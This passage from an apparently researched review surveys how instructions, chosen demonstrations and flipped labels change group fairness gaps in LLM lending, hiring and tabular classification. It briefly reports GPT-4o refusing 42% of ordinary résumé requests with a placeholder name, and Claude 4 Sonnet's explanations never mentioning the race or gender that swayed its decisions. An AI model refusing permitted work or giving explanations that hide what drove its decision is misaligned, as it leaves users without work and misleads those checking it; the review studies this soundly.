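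Self-refinement does not involve choosing among many candidates, so its ratios are more trustworthy in this respect. However, its batches are small. With 20 women and 20 men, a model with equal selection rates overall would still exceed the 15-point limit by chance in roughly a quarter of batches, and would then flip labels unnecessarily. The limit can also be too loose. Rates of 32% and 40% give a ratio of 0.8 but differ by only eight points, so the model would not change the labels. This may partly explain why the method failed on ACS Public Coverage, where parity got slightly worse for both models. Cherepanova and colleagues add that similar people may receive different labels, since a person's label can depend on who else is in the batch.

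### Lending and hiring decisions

Early evidence for plain instructions was encouraging. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had a language model write 70 yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, then gave the resulting 9,450 prompts to Claude 2.0. Their discrimination score is the difference between the log odds of a "yes" for a given person and for a 60-year-old white man. Without a fairness instruction, the model favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60.

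Two instructions worked especially well. One told the model that the law forbids considering protected characteristics. The other added a request to imagine the profile without those characteristics. Both lowered the average score to about 0.15. A score of that size would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to about 54%. The new decisions had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones, so the model's judgements stayed largely the same. But the questions had no correct answers, so Tamkin and colleagues could not measure accuracy. They also warned that longer documents, such as full résumés, might give different results.

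Bowen and colleagues tested instructions on mortgage applications. They took 1,000 real American applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining two races (Black and white) with three credit scores. GPT-4 Turbo recommended whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. Its approval rate was 8.5 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and the interest rates it recommended for them were 0.35 percentage points higher. Among applicants with a credit score of about 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points.

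Bowen and colleagues added "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question to GPT-4 Turbo. This eliminated the approval gap between Black and white applicants at all credit scores and reduced the interest rate gap by about 60%, to 0.14 points. The instruction also lowered the rates offered to white applicants by about 0.11 points, so it did more than remove the effect of race, and a lender would have to check whether the new rates still covered the risk. They tried the instruction only on this model, although they had found higher rates for Black applicants in all eight models they examined.

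They also tried "use no bias" only where the prompt stated the applicant's race, so whether it would remove the smaller gaps found in separate tests without a stated race is untested. In those tests, applicants with distinctively Black names had a 1.3-point lower approval rate and 0.10-point higher interest rates. Applicants from the city with the largest Black share in their state were charged rates 0.06 points higher than those from the city with the smallest.

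Later work on hiring is less encouraging. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés from information technology workers, with names and pronouns changed to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. When the prompt contained little more than the résumé and the instruction, gaps in interview recommendations between groups were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With text from Meta, the average racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to about 12 percentage points, and the gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to between 7 and 9 points. All of these gaps favoured Black candidates, and those in the three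 commercial models persisted after the researchers removed Meta's passages about diversity.

Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer reduced the racial gap to 0 to 4 points. The gap rose again, to 5 to 8 points, when the prompt also instructed the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning did not help detect the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's name, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

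Acceptance rates may partly explain this. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple setting and 40% with the company text added. A high acceptance rate leaves little room for a gap, as with GPT-3.5 on German Credit, so the instructions may never have removed the bias, even though it didn't show in the simple test. But acceptance rates cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's gap grew from about 1 to 7 points while its acceptance rate fell only from 75% to 59%.

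*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) found that instructing models to ignore gender barely changed their preference for women. The researchers converted 60 résumés to a standard Japanese format, attached 12 pairs of male and female names, and had five models score each candidate from 1 to 10. Women scored 0.16 points higher than men with the same résumé. With a Japanese instruction to disregard name and gender and not to infer gender from the name, the advantage was 0.14 points, and the change was not statistically significant. The advantage shrank somewhat in GPT-4o and grew in Llama 3.3 70B.

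Removing the name worked much better. In the four models that Hoffstedde and colleagues could test this way, it cut women's advantage from 0.139 points to almost nothing. This follows from the design, since the male and female versions are identical without the name. Real résumés contain other clues to a candidate's group. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names but added membership of an alumni group, candidates linked to historically Black colleges had an advantage of up to 13 points, even with the anti-bias instructions. One side effect of removing names was that GPT-4o refused 42% of requests in which a placeholder had replaced the name.

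Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the model's internal activations. They located the directions that distinguish race and gender, and set each person's value along those directions to the midpoint between the groups. This kept average gaps below 2.5 points even with the company text. The method requires access to the model's internals, so users of most commercial models have to rely on instructions or removing information.

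*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) measured how instructions affect accuracy, which none of these lending and hiring experiments did. It tested a small Llama model on three tasks with known answers. Fairness prompting narrowed the gaps in some cases but substantially reduced accuracy.

### Why one wording does not carry over

Karvonen and Marks report results for each of their four instructions. The table shows the racial gap with Meta's company text, in percentage points in favour of Black candidates.

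| Instruction | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reminder that discrimination is illegal | 11.3 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Warning against discrimination in either direction | 7.1 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| Request to check for hidden assumptions | 7.5 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 14.9 |
| Long statement on equal opportunity | 9.6 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 13.0 |

The short legal reminder was the best instruction for GPT-4o and the worst for Claude. Each rate comes from fewer than 250 decisions, so differences of two or three points may be chance, but larger ones are less likely to be. Legal wording also gave mixed results in other studies. Tamkin and colleagues found it among the best options for Claude 2.0. When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to comply with fair-lending laws, the approval gap fell by 70% and the interest rate gap by 30%, clearly less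 than with "use no bias".

One reason is that models start with different gaps. An instruction that raises the selection rate for women by a fixed amount could produce parity in one model, fall short in another and overshoot in a third. In Cherepanova and colleagues' search, for example, a long instruction that ended by giving slightly more weight to women brought Mistral 7B's parity ratio on German Credit to 0.993. An almost identical instruction that gave the extra weight to men left the ratio at 0.817, about the same as with no instruction.

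Models also do not follow instructions literally. On ACS Income, telling Mistral 7B to select women with a probability 3% higher than men's gave a ratio of 0.98, while 1% gave 0.86. If the model were following the numbers, such a small change in the requested rate could not produce that difference. The instruction that worked best for the same model on Adult told it to use features that are statistically independent of both income and gender, which, taken literally, would leave nothing useful for predicting income. A reasonable-sounding instruction can even make the results less fair. Llama 3 8B had a ratio of 0.78 on Adult with no fairness instruction, but 0.67 when told to balance selection rates across levels of education. Replacing education with marital status gave 0.999.

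Instructions have worked best when the prompt states the protected attribute, the description is short, and the gap comes from the model's direct response to that attribute, as in the mortgage experiment. They are much less reliable when the prompt contains a realistic amount of other information. Asking a model to ignore an attribute also cannot equalize selection rates between groups whose other features differ. Neither the wording nor the model's reputation predicts the result, so users need to test an instruction with the exact model and full prompt they intend to use, on people whose records were not used to choose the wording.

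## Labelled examples in the prompt

A fairness instruction describes the result the user wants but contains no information about outcomes in the data, such as income, loan repayment or reoffending. Demonstrations supply that information because each one includes a real person's recorded outcome. The user can choose how many women to include in a set of demonstrations and how many of those women have the favourable label. Most attempts to narrow group gaps with demonstrations rely on choices like these.

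### How examples can move a gap

Many researchers describe in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which evidence shifts a prior belief. Applied to classification, the prior is the model's zero-shot leaning for a record $x$, and the demonstrations are the evidence. Write $\ell_0(x)$ for the zero-shot log odds, which is the logarithm of the probability of the favourable label divided by the probability of the unfavourable one. After $k$ demonstrations, the log odds are

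$$\ell_k(x) = \ell_0(x) + w(x)\,k^{1-\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

Here $w(x)$ is the direction and strength of the evidence for that record, and it depends on which demonstrations are in the prompt. The exponent makes the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples. With $\alpha = 0.5$, four times as many examples only double the evidence.

This is an idealization. Suppose two people have the same record except for sex, and the zero-shot log odds are -1 for the woman and 0.5 for the man. Their chances of the favourable label are then 27% and 62%. Demonstrations can narrow this gap of 35 points in several ways:

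- They can push everyone in the same direction. If most demonstrations are of low earners and lower both people's log odds by 2, the chances fall to 5% and 18%. The gap shrinks to about 13 points, but the woman's chance has dropped from 43% of the man's to 26%.
- They can push one group more than the other. Demonstrations of high-earning women that raise only the woman's log odds by 1.5 would close the gap completely.
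- They can outweigh the prior. With enough examples, the zero-shot leaning hardly matters, and predictions follow the pattern in the labels. On Adult, that pattern is itself unequal, so even perfect learning would leave a statistical parity gap of -0.195.

The formula comes from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025), which fitted it to the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on held-out data, though those tests used yes-or-no questions rather than records of people. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025), language models continued sequences of biased coin flips. The models updated in a broadly Bayesian way, and most of their errors came from skewed priors rather than faulty updating. Evidence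 in the prompt also outweighed explicit statements about the coin's bias. If the same holds for decisions about people, examples should have more influence than instructions.

The Bayesian account has limits, as the title of *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) suggests. A strict Bayesian would give the same answer regardless of the order of the examples, but language models do not always do so. Researchers also cannot calculate $w(x)$ from a set of demonstrations in advance, so they have to try the set and measure what happens.

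### Fifty random examples

For each person GPT-3.5 had to classify, Liu and colleagues drew 50 random labelled records from the training data and put them in the prompt. On Adult, the statistical parity gap narrowed from -0.399 to -0.257 and the equal opportunity gap from -0.483 to -0.271. On COMPAS, the statistical parity gap narrowed from -0.423 to -0.252 and the equal opportunity gap from -0.334 to -0.214.

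| Group | Favourable predictions | True positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 6.5% → 8.2% | 35.7% → 42.9% | 89.8% → 89.9% |
| Adult, men | 46.4% → 33.9% | 84.0% → 70.0% | 74.2% → 78.1% |
| COMPAS, African-American | 39.5% → 36.2% | 56.0% → 49.5% | 65.7% → 63.3% |
| COMPAS, others | 81.7% → 61.4% | 89.3% → 70.9% | 66.3% → 64.2% |

The gaps narrowed mostly because the advantaged group did worse. On Adult, the fall in men's favourable predictions accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the reduction in the parity gap, though the model also correctly identified more of the high-earning women, 43% instead of 36%. On COMPAS, fewer of the African-American defendants who did not reoffend got the correct prediction than before, and the gap narrowed only because the drop was larger for the other defendants who did not reoffend.

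These shifts fit the idea that evidence outweighs the prior. GPT-3.5 had greatly overestimated how many men earn more than $50,000, and the examples brought its predicted rate for men close to the true 30.4%. They also brought its predicted rate for non-African-American defendants close to the base rate of 60.9% for white defendants, but its predicted rate for African-American defendants stayed about 11 points below their base rate.

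Results on German Credit changed most. The share of applicants GPT-3.5 rated as good risks fell from 98% to about 34%, and accuracy rose from 47% to 61% for women and from 56% to 61% for men. Both gaps stayed close to zero (0.011 and 0.003), even though the model no longer gave nearly everyone the same answer. These gaps are still hard to interpret because the dataset's sex column is flawed.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the remaining gaps on Adult and COMPAS are wider than those of traditional classifiers. On Adult this is clearly true for equal opportunity, where the gap of 0.271 is more than twice the neural network's 0.123. On COMPAS, however, the parity gap of -0.252 is slightly smaller than the random forest's -0.271, and the equal opportunity gaps (-0.214 and -0.199) are too close to tell apart. Fifty examples removed most of GPT-3.5's extra gap on COMPAS and lowered its accuracy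 by about two points.

### Choosing the examples

Randomly drawn examples reproduce the imbalance of the data. High-earning women make up less than 4% of the Adult dataset, so more than half of random sets of 16 examples contain none, and a set of 50 contains about two on average. Researchers have therefore tried to control who appears in the prompt.

The simplest rule is to balance the demonstrations by group and by label. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, half of the 16 demonstrations come from the disadvantaged group and half have the favourable label. Eight high-earning men and eight low-earning women would meet both conditions, but gender would then predict the label perfectly. Including four people from each combination of group and label is safer.

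A second rule takes all the examples from the disadvantaged group. Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, reported that including members of this group made predictions fairer. One of their sets consisted only of women with low incomes, but Li and colleagues describe the corresponding set in their own study as women with high incomes. Li and colleagues' accuracy and recall figures for GPT-4o-mini on Adult imply that this set produced fewer high-income predictions than a balanced one. Examples of low earners would be expected to have this effect, so Li and colleagues may in fact have used women with low incomes.

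Hu and colleagues also proposed a search that first groups the training records into clusters of similar people and takes representatives from each as candidate examples, so that the candidates cover the whole dataset. A genetic algorithm then scores sets of candidates on fairness and accuracy and builds new sets from the better ones. Li and colleagues combined this search with each of the fixed compositions above.

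#### Searching separately for each batch

A good set of examples for one person may be a poor set for another. Chhikara, Ghosh and Chakraborty (2025), in *SMITE*, choose new examples for every batch of 20 people, as follows:

1. For each person in the batch, find the 15 most similar training records of the same sex.
2. Set the closest record aside as a stand-in for that person. Its true label is known, so the 20 stand-ins form a small test set that resembles the batch.
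3. Start a separate list of examples for each person, containing only the second-closest record.
4. Use each list in turn as the demonstrations, classify the stand-ins, and compute the error, which is the average of the misclassification rate and the absolute statistical parity gap.
5. Combine all the lists into one prompt and compute its error too.
6. Add the next-closest record to the list with the highest error, and repeat from step 4.

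After ten rounds, the combined set with the lowest error becomes the prompt for the real batch of 20 people. As written, the procedure calls the model 210 times before classifying them.

The table gives unsigned statistical parity gaps by sex on Adult. "Nearest record" means using only the closest same-sex record for each person in the batch, with no search.

| Model | Zero-shot | Random | Nearest record | SMITE |
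|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.228 | 0.218 | 0.184 | 0.148 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.186 | 0.150 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.340 | 0.352 | 0.230 | 0.202 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.302 | 0.172 | 0.162 | 0.133 |

SMITE produced the smallest gap in every model, and also the smallest gap between the sexes on COMPAS. On Adult, GPT-4o-mini was the only model that random examples helped much, and most of Gemini's improvement came from simply using similar records. The search narrowed the gap by a further 0.03 to 0.04. It also made Llama and Mixtral about one percentage point less accurate than the nearest records did, and the other two models slightly more accurate.

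Llama's result depends on the measure. Its parity gap fell from 0.228 to 0.148, but the distance of its disparate impact ratio from 1 rose from 0.359 to 0.404. This can happen when both groups receive fewer favourable predictions, as in the first case of the log-odds example. Chhikara and colleagues report that Llama's combined error fell to 0.148, but that figure is the parity gap alone. Their formula gives 0.195, still the lowest of the four models.

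#### Nearest neighbours with a chosen share of positive labels

Cherepanova and colleagues directly changed the examples shown for each group. To classify a woman, they retrieved the women most similar to her, and to classify a man, the most similar men. They assumed that no true labels were available, so they labelled these neighbours with the model's own zero-shot answers. They then varied the share of neighbours with the favourable label, testing six shares for each sex, from 10% to 100%, in all 36 combinations.

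Raising the share of positive examples for women raised women's selection rate in every model and dataset. On Adult, a high enough share pushed it above men's. When the researchers repeated the test with random examples instead of neighbours, the share of positive labels had no clear effect. An unrelated record seems to contribute little to $w(x)$, even when its label is positive.

The best combinations brought all three models close to parity. On Adult, Mistral 7B's parity ratio rose from 0.36 to 0.93, while its accuracy fell from 83% to 80%. With a rewritten instruction, it reached a ratio of only 0.55. Mixtral's ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.91 and its accuracy fell by three points; Llama 3 8B's ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.94 and its accuracy fell by one point. The researchers again used the test set to find combinations with a ratio of at least 0.9, so the reported ratios are somewhat inflated.

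Improving parity sometimes worsened equalized odds, as expected when base rates differ. On ACS Income, Mistral 7B's parity ratio rose from 0.86 to 0.99 with no loss of accuracy, but its equalized odds ratio fell from 0.89 to 0.59. The method may also face the same legal obstacle as an instruction to favour women, because the prompts for two applicants who differ only in sex contain different examples and different shares of positive labels.

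#### Balancing for one attribute at a time

A set of examples balanced by sex can still be unbalanced by race. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem outside tabular data in *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, where they asked a model that accepts images to detect glaucoma in eye scans. With eight similar scans as examples, the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 5.1 to 3.2 percentage points by gender and from 11.3 to 4.2 by race, but rose from 13.2 to 15.0 by ethnicity.

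Their own method selects similar examples in equal numbers from each combination of group and label. It reduced the difference between ethnic groups to 6.4 points, but its average over the three attributes was 5.75 points, hardly better than the 6.08 for random examples. That ranking is uncertain because another table in the same paper lists the gender and race figures given above for similar scans as the balanced method's results. *Let The Jury Decide* (Halim, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes another selection method, based on incremental greedy evaluation.

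### Results on six tasks

Li and colleagues ran most of these selection rules on GPT-4o-mini, using their natural test sets. The table gives unsigned statistical parity gaps. "Search" is the clustering and genetic search with a balanced composition, and the last column is the average for traditional classifiers after eight mitigation methods.

| Task | Zero-shot | Random | Balanced | Disadvantaged group only | Search | Traditional, mitigated |
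|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.262 | 0.145 | 0.156 | 0.152 | 0.088 | 0.108 |
| Adult, race | 0.213 | 0.124 | 0.151 | 0.108 | 0.068 | 0.060 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.015 | 0.070 | 0.156 | 0.127 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.608 | 0.393 | 0.551 | 0.505 | 0.155 | 0.116 |
| Credit, sex | 0.087 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| Credit, age | 0.018 | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.104 | 0.014 | 0.035 |

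On Adult, any of these sets of examples was better than none. Random examples nearly halved the parity gap by sex and reduced the equal opportunity gap from 0.179 to 0.079, while accuracy rose from 76.8% to 77.5%. Balanced examples worked even better on COMPAS by sex, where both gaps almost disappeared (0.015 and 0.026) and accuracy stayed at 64%.

The same rule failed on COMPAS by race. Balanced examples left an equal opportunity gap of 0.675, compared with 0.778 zero-shot, and accuracy fell from 64.3% to 60.8%. Random examples did better but still left a gap of 0.524. GPT-4o-mini's leaning by race may have been too strong for 16 examples to overcome, especially since a balanced set provides no net evidence in favour of either group. There were also only three runs, each using a single random set for everyone, so the difference between random and balanced examples may partly reflect which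 records were drawn. Liu and colleagues avoided this by drawing a new set for every person.

When the model predicted credit default, random examples widened the parity gap between age groups from 0.018 to 0.100. The original gap was small partly because the model labelled about 93% of clients as non-defaulters. Judging by the accuracy and recall figures, the examples reduced that share to about 62%, which left much more room for a difference between age groups. The model caught more defaulters but wrongly flagged many more clients, and its accuracy fell from 77.9% to 67.4%, compared with about 78% for labelling everyone a non-defaulter.

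The search had the opposite effect on COMPAS by race. It reduced the parity gap from 0.608 to 0.155, but the figures imply that the model now predicted no reoffending for roughly 85% of defendants. On Adult by sex, the search reduced the share of high earners that GPT-4o-mini identified from about 76% to about 36%. Some of the search's small gaps therefore come from the model giving nearly everyone the same answer. The search was also unreliable. When it drew examples only from the disadvantaged group, with balanced labels, the parity gap on COMPAS by race was still 0.609, and the equal opportunity gap by sex on Adult grew to 0.196.

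### Balanced and natural test sets

Earlier studies reported better results for carefully chosen examples, which Li and colleagues attribute largely to artificially balanced test sets. On natural samples of Adult, they found increases of 138% for statistical parity, 50% for equal opportunity and 36% for the average odds difference. These figures combine the results for sex and race. The increases are easier to interpret when the two are separated, using averages over the eight demonstration methods.

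| Attribute and measure | Balanced sample | Natural sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, statistical parity | 0.065 | 0.150 |
| Sex, equal opportunity | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| Race, statistical parity | 0.042 | 0.106 |
| Race, equal opportunity | 0.076 | 0.162 |

The parity gap by sex rose by 0.085 on the natural sample, but the model did not treat women any worse. Base rates can explain almost all of the increase. With these methods, the true positive rate is about 0.47 higher than the false positive rate. Multiplying this by the 0.195 difference in base rates gives about 0.09, which is the amount that base rates alone add to the gap.

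The equal opportunity gap by sex hardly changed, so the whole average increase in that measure comes from race. A natural sample of 512 people from Adult includes only about a dozen high earners who are not white, so changing the prediction for one of them moves the group's true positive rate by about eight percentage points. On the much larger full natural test set, the same eight methods had an average equal opportunity gap by race of 0.070, slightly below the balanced sample's 0.076. This strongly suggests that the 0.162 is noise.

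Balanced test sets therefore make statistical parity look better but, on this evidence, not equal opportunity. They also cannot explain every favourable result. Li and colleagues list Liu and colleagues among the studies that used balanced test sets, but the latter's group rates for GPT-3.5 on Adult and COMPAS fit only the natural base rates. Balancing better explains the results of Hu and colleagues, which imply equal numbers of high and low earners. It also seems to apply to Chhikara and colleagues, because their accuracy, precision and F1 scores on Adult match a test set where half the people have high incomes. Their parity gaps would probably be larger on a natural sample.

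### Comparison with traditional mitigation

Few studies had compared demonstrations with established methods for making traditional classifiers fairer. Li and colleagues did so on the same tasks, with the same train-test split. Averaged over the six tasks, the traditional methods had statistical parity gaps 48% smaller, equal opportunity gaps 60% smaller and accuracy 11% higher than GPT-4o-mini with demonstrations. The difference in fairness was statistically significant in 13 of 18 comparisons.

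Averages over eight methods include some that nobody would choose, such as label flipping on COMPAS. A user would want to compare the best methods of each kind, and the result of that comparison depends on the dataset. On Adult by sex, the search reduced GPT-4o-mini's gaps to 0.088 and 0.028 at 81.7% accuracy. MAAT, a traditional method that trains one model for accuracy and another for fairness and combines their predictions, had gaps of 0.102 and 0.060 at 84.4%. The language model was slightly fairer by these measures, but it identified only about a third of the high earners, compared with about half for MAAT.

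On COMPAS by race, the traditional methods clearly outperformed demonstrations. Correlation tuning, which adjusts the training data to weaken the statistical link between race and the label, cut the average parity gap from 0.287 to 0.080 and the equal opportunity gap from 0.236 to 0.058. Accuracy fell only from 64.6% to 64.3%. The smallest parity gap from any set of demonstrations was 0.111, with an equal opportunity gap of 0.185, and in that case the model predicted no reoffending for about nine in ten defendants.

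Stronger language models did not change the overall result. The table shows unsigned gaps by sex on Adult before and after adding demonstrations. The "after" figure is an average over the eight methods.

| Model | Statistical parity | Equal opportunity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.262 → 0.207 | 0.316 → 0.161 | 83.3% → 75.0% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 0.250 → 0.231 | 0.289 → 0.147 | 82.4% → 75.8% |
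| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.445 → 0.156 | 0.492 → 0.083 | 75.0% → 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.290 → 0.246 | 0.142 → 0.186 | 77.7% → 80.4% |
| Traditional classifiers, eight mitigation methods | 0.181 → 0.108 | 0.096 → 0.093 | 84.9% → 83.4% |

DeepSeek started with the widest gaps and improved most. Its equal opportunity gap ended up smaller than the traditional average, but its accuracy was eight points lower. Gemini became more accurate but less fair on equal opportunity. GPT-5's average accuracy is lower because it includes label flipping, which reduced accuracy on the race task to 53.6%. With the search and examples from only the disadvantaged group, GPT-5 was 82.7% accurate and had gaps of 0.163 and 0.074. These results are good for a language model and similar to those of the traditional classifiers without mitigation.

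The traditional classifiers, however, learned from tens of thousands of Adult records, while the language models were given 16. The comparison therefore applies to an organization that already has a large labelled dataset, but not to one with only a few labelled cases.

Cherepanova and colleagues tested that situation by training fairness-constrained boosted decision trees on only 50 labelled people. On Adult, the trees were 76% accurate with a parity ratio of 0.57. Llama 3 8B with chosen neighbours was equally accurate and had a ratio of 0.94. On ACS Public Coverage, the trees reached 63% accuracy and a ratio of 0.81, compared with 61% and 0.96 for Llama. The language model had an advantage because its settings were picked using the test set, but the difference on Adult is too large for that to explain fully.

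## Flipping the labels of the examples

Demonstrations with correct labels pass on whatever inequality the data contain. Label flipping is meant to counteract this, for example by labelling a low-earning woman as a high earner. Liu and colleagues flipped the label of every demonstration they gave GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues later flipped only selected labels, in favour of the disadvantaged group.

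### What the flipped examples contain

About 11% of women and 30% of men in Adult have high incomes. If a random set of demonstrations matches those rates, flipping every label turns them into 89% and 70%. In general, a group's share of favourable labels changes from $p_g$ to $1-p_g$, so the difference between the groups keeps its size and changes sign:

$$(1-p_d)-(1-p_a) = -(p_d-p_a).$$

On Adult, the difference goes from -0.195 to +0.195, and the prompt now favours women.

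A typical set of 50 examples has about 17 women and 33 men. With true labels, two of the women and ten of the men are high earners. After flipping, 15 of the women and 23 of the men are labeled as high earners. The prompt therefore contains 38 high incomes instead of 12, which could make the model predict high incomes more often for everyone. Flipping also reverses every other link between a person's traits and income in the examples. Graduates and people who work long hours now tend to have low incomes, although the user only wanted to change the link between sex and income.

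### Results for GPT-3.5

Liu and colleagues flipped the labels but otherwise used the same procedure as for correctly labelled examples. Each accuracy row lists the disadvantaged group first.

| Dataset and measure | Zero-shot | True labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, statistical parity gap | -0.399 | -0.257 | -0.148 |
| Adult, equal opportunity gap | -0.483 | -0.271 | 0.037 |
| Adult, accuracy | 89.8% / 74.2% | 89.9% / 78.1% | 68.2% / 61.4% |
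| COMPAS, statistical parity gap | -0.423 | -0.252 | 0.028 |
| COMPAS, equal opportunity gap | -0.334 | -0.214 | 0.077 |
| COMPAS, accuracy | 65.7% / 66.3% | 63.3% / 64.2% | 48.2% / 41.2% |
| German Credit, statistical parity gap | -0.004 | 0.011 | 0.057 |
| German Credit, equal opportunity gap | 0.028 | 0.003 | 0.170 |
| German Credit, accuracy | 47.1% / 55.6% | 61.0% / 60.6% | 61.4% / 55.9% |

On Adult, flipping the labels almost closed the equal opportunity gap. GPT-3.5 correctly identified 80.0% of high-earning women and 76.3% of high-earning men. But flipping also led to many false positives. The accuracy figures imply that the model predicted a high income for about 40% of women and 55% of men, compared with 8% and 34% when the labels were true. Its overall accuracy was about 64%, well below the 76% it would have reached by predicting a low income for everyone.

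A little under half of the remaining parity gap of -0.148 comes from the difference in base rates. Most of the rest comes from the difference in false positive rates, which were about 34% for women and 45% for men.

Even so, GPT-3.5 did not learn the reversed link between income and features such as education. High-earning women were still much more likely than low-earning women to get the favourable prediction (80% against 34%). This 46-point gap was slightly larger than the 40-point gap with true labels. For men, the gap shrank from about 52 points to 31. The flipped examples mostly raised the rate of high-income predictions, far more for women than for men.

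With flipped labels on COMPAS, GPT-3.5 predicted no reoffending more often for defendants who reoffended than for those who did not. Overall, it made this prediction for about half of the African-American defendants and about half of the others. Among African-American defendants, it did so for 48% of those who did not reoffend and about 52% of those who did. Among other defendants, the figures were 40% and about 58%. Tossing a coin for each defendant would be more accurate, at 50%, and would have a smaller expected gap between the groups, at zero.

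A coin flip has no parity gap because it ignores everyone's record. Discarding some of the information in a model's answers also shrinks the gap. Suppose a program used GPT-3.5's zero-shot answer for a random 37% of the people in Adult and predicted a low income for the rest. Its parity gap would be 0.37 × (-0.399) = -0.148, the same as with flipped labels, and it would be about 77% accurate. This smaller gap would not make the program a fairer judge of income. However, its equal opportunity gap would still be -0.179, whereas Liu and colleagues found a gap of 0.037 with flipped labels, so flipping the labels did change how the model treated high-earning women.

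Liu and colleagues write that flipping the labels reduced bias on all three datasets, but in their German Credit results the equal opportunity gap rose from 0.003 with true labels to 0.170 with flipped labels, in women's favour. The increase may be due to chance. The reported rates are consistent with a test set with only 19 women and 36 men who were good risks, and three women account for most of the increase. Accuracy for women was almost the same with true and flipped labels, which suggests that GPT-3.5 learned little from the labels on this dataset.

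### Whether models follow wrong labels

The difference between Adult and COMPAS relates to an older dispute over how much demonstration labels matter. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in sets of 16 examples with random ones and tested six language models on tasks such as classifying sentiment and detecting hate speech. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the model the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. Making every label wrong did more damage in one case, lowering GPT-J's performance on classification tasks by nearly 10%, but even these examples were better than none.

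Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed that conclusion. They looked at the probabilities that models assigned to each label, which can change a lot while accuracy hardly changes. When a model could do the task at all, random labels almost always made these probabilities worse, and more so with larger models and longer prompts. The models could also learn a wholly new task from examples, which was to identify which of two researchers had written a private message. But when the labels contradicted what a model had learned in pretraining, its performance levelled off before it fully adopted the new rule, and extra instructions did not fix this. The models also gave more weight to examples near the end of the prompt.

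Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) focused on model size in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They flipped a growing share of the labels in the prompt but scored the answers against the true labels. On a task with two balanced classes, accuracy below 50% then means that a model has followed the flipped examples. With every label flipped, one of OpenAI's larger models fell from 90.3% accuracy to 22.5%, while the GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, made models more resistant to the flipped labels. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned versions did not drop below chance.

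Later studies support both patterns. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the experiment with 1,000 test prompts per dataset, and flipped labels again affected larger models more. Instruction tuning had weakened models' ability to follow flipped labels, and *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that further training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored it.

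Recent work disagrees about whether small models can follow flipped labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and argues that they cannot flip their labels to match the examples. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero, but this rate would be zero for any model, because it counts predictions that match both the true label and the flipped one, even though the two differ. The accuracy figures are more informative. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 79.3% over eight tasks with eight correctly labelled examples and 52.8% with eight flipped ones. On one set of film reviews, 52.6% of its answers followed the flipped labels. The model was therefore influenced by both the examples and its earlier training, and each added example moved it further from its zero-shot answers.

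By contrast, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested learned flipped labels from examples, including some with only about 1.3 billion parameters. In *Learn to Select*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that reversed labels could substantially affect Qwen2.5-7B, though less so when the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. They suggest that swapping those labels clashes less with the meaning of the text than calling a positive review negative does. Fine-tuning may help where examples fail. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested flipped labels on a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, and found that models given only examples did very badly while fine-tuned models did much better.

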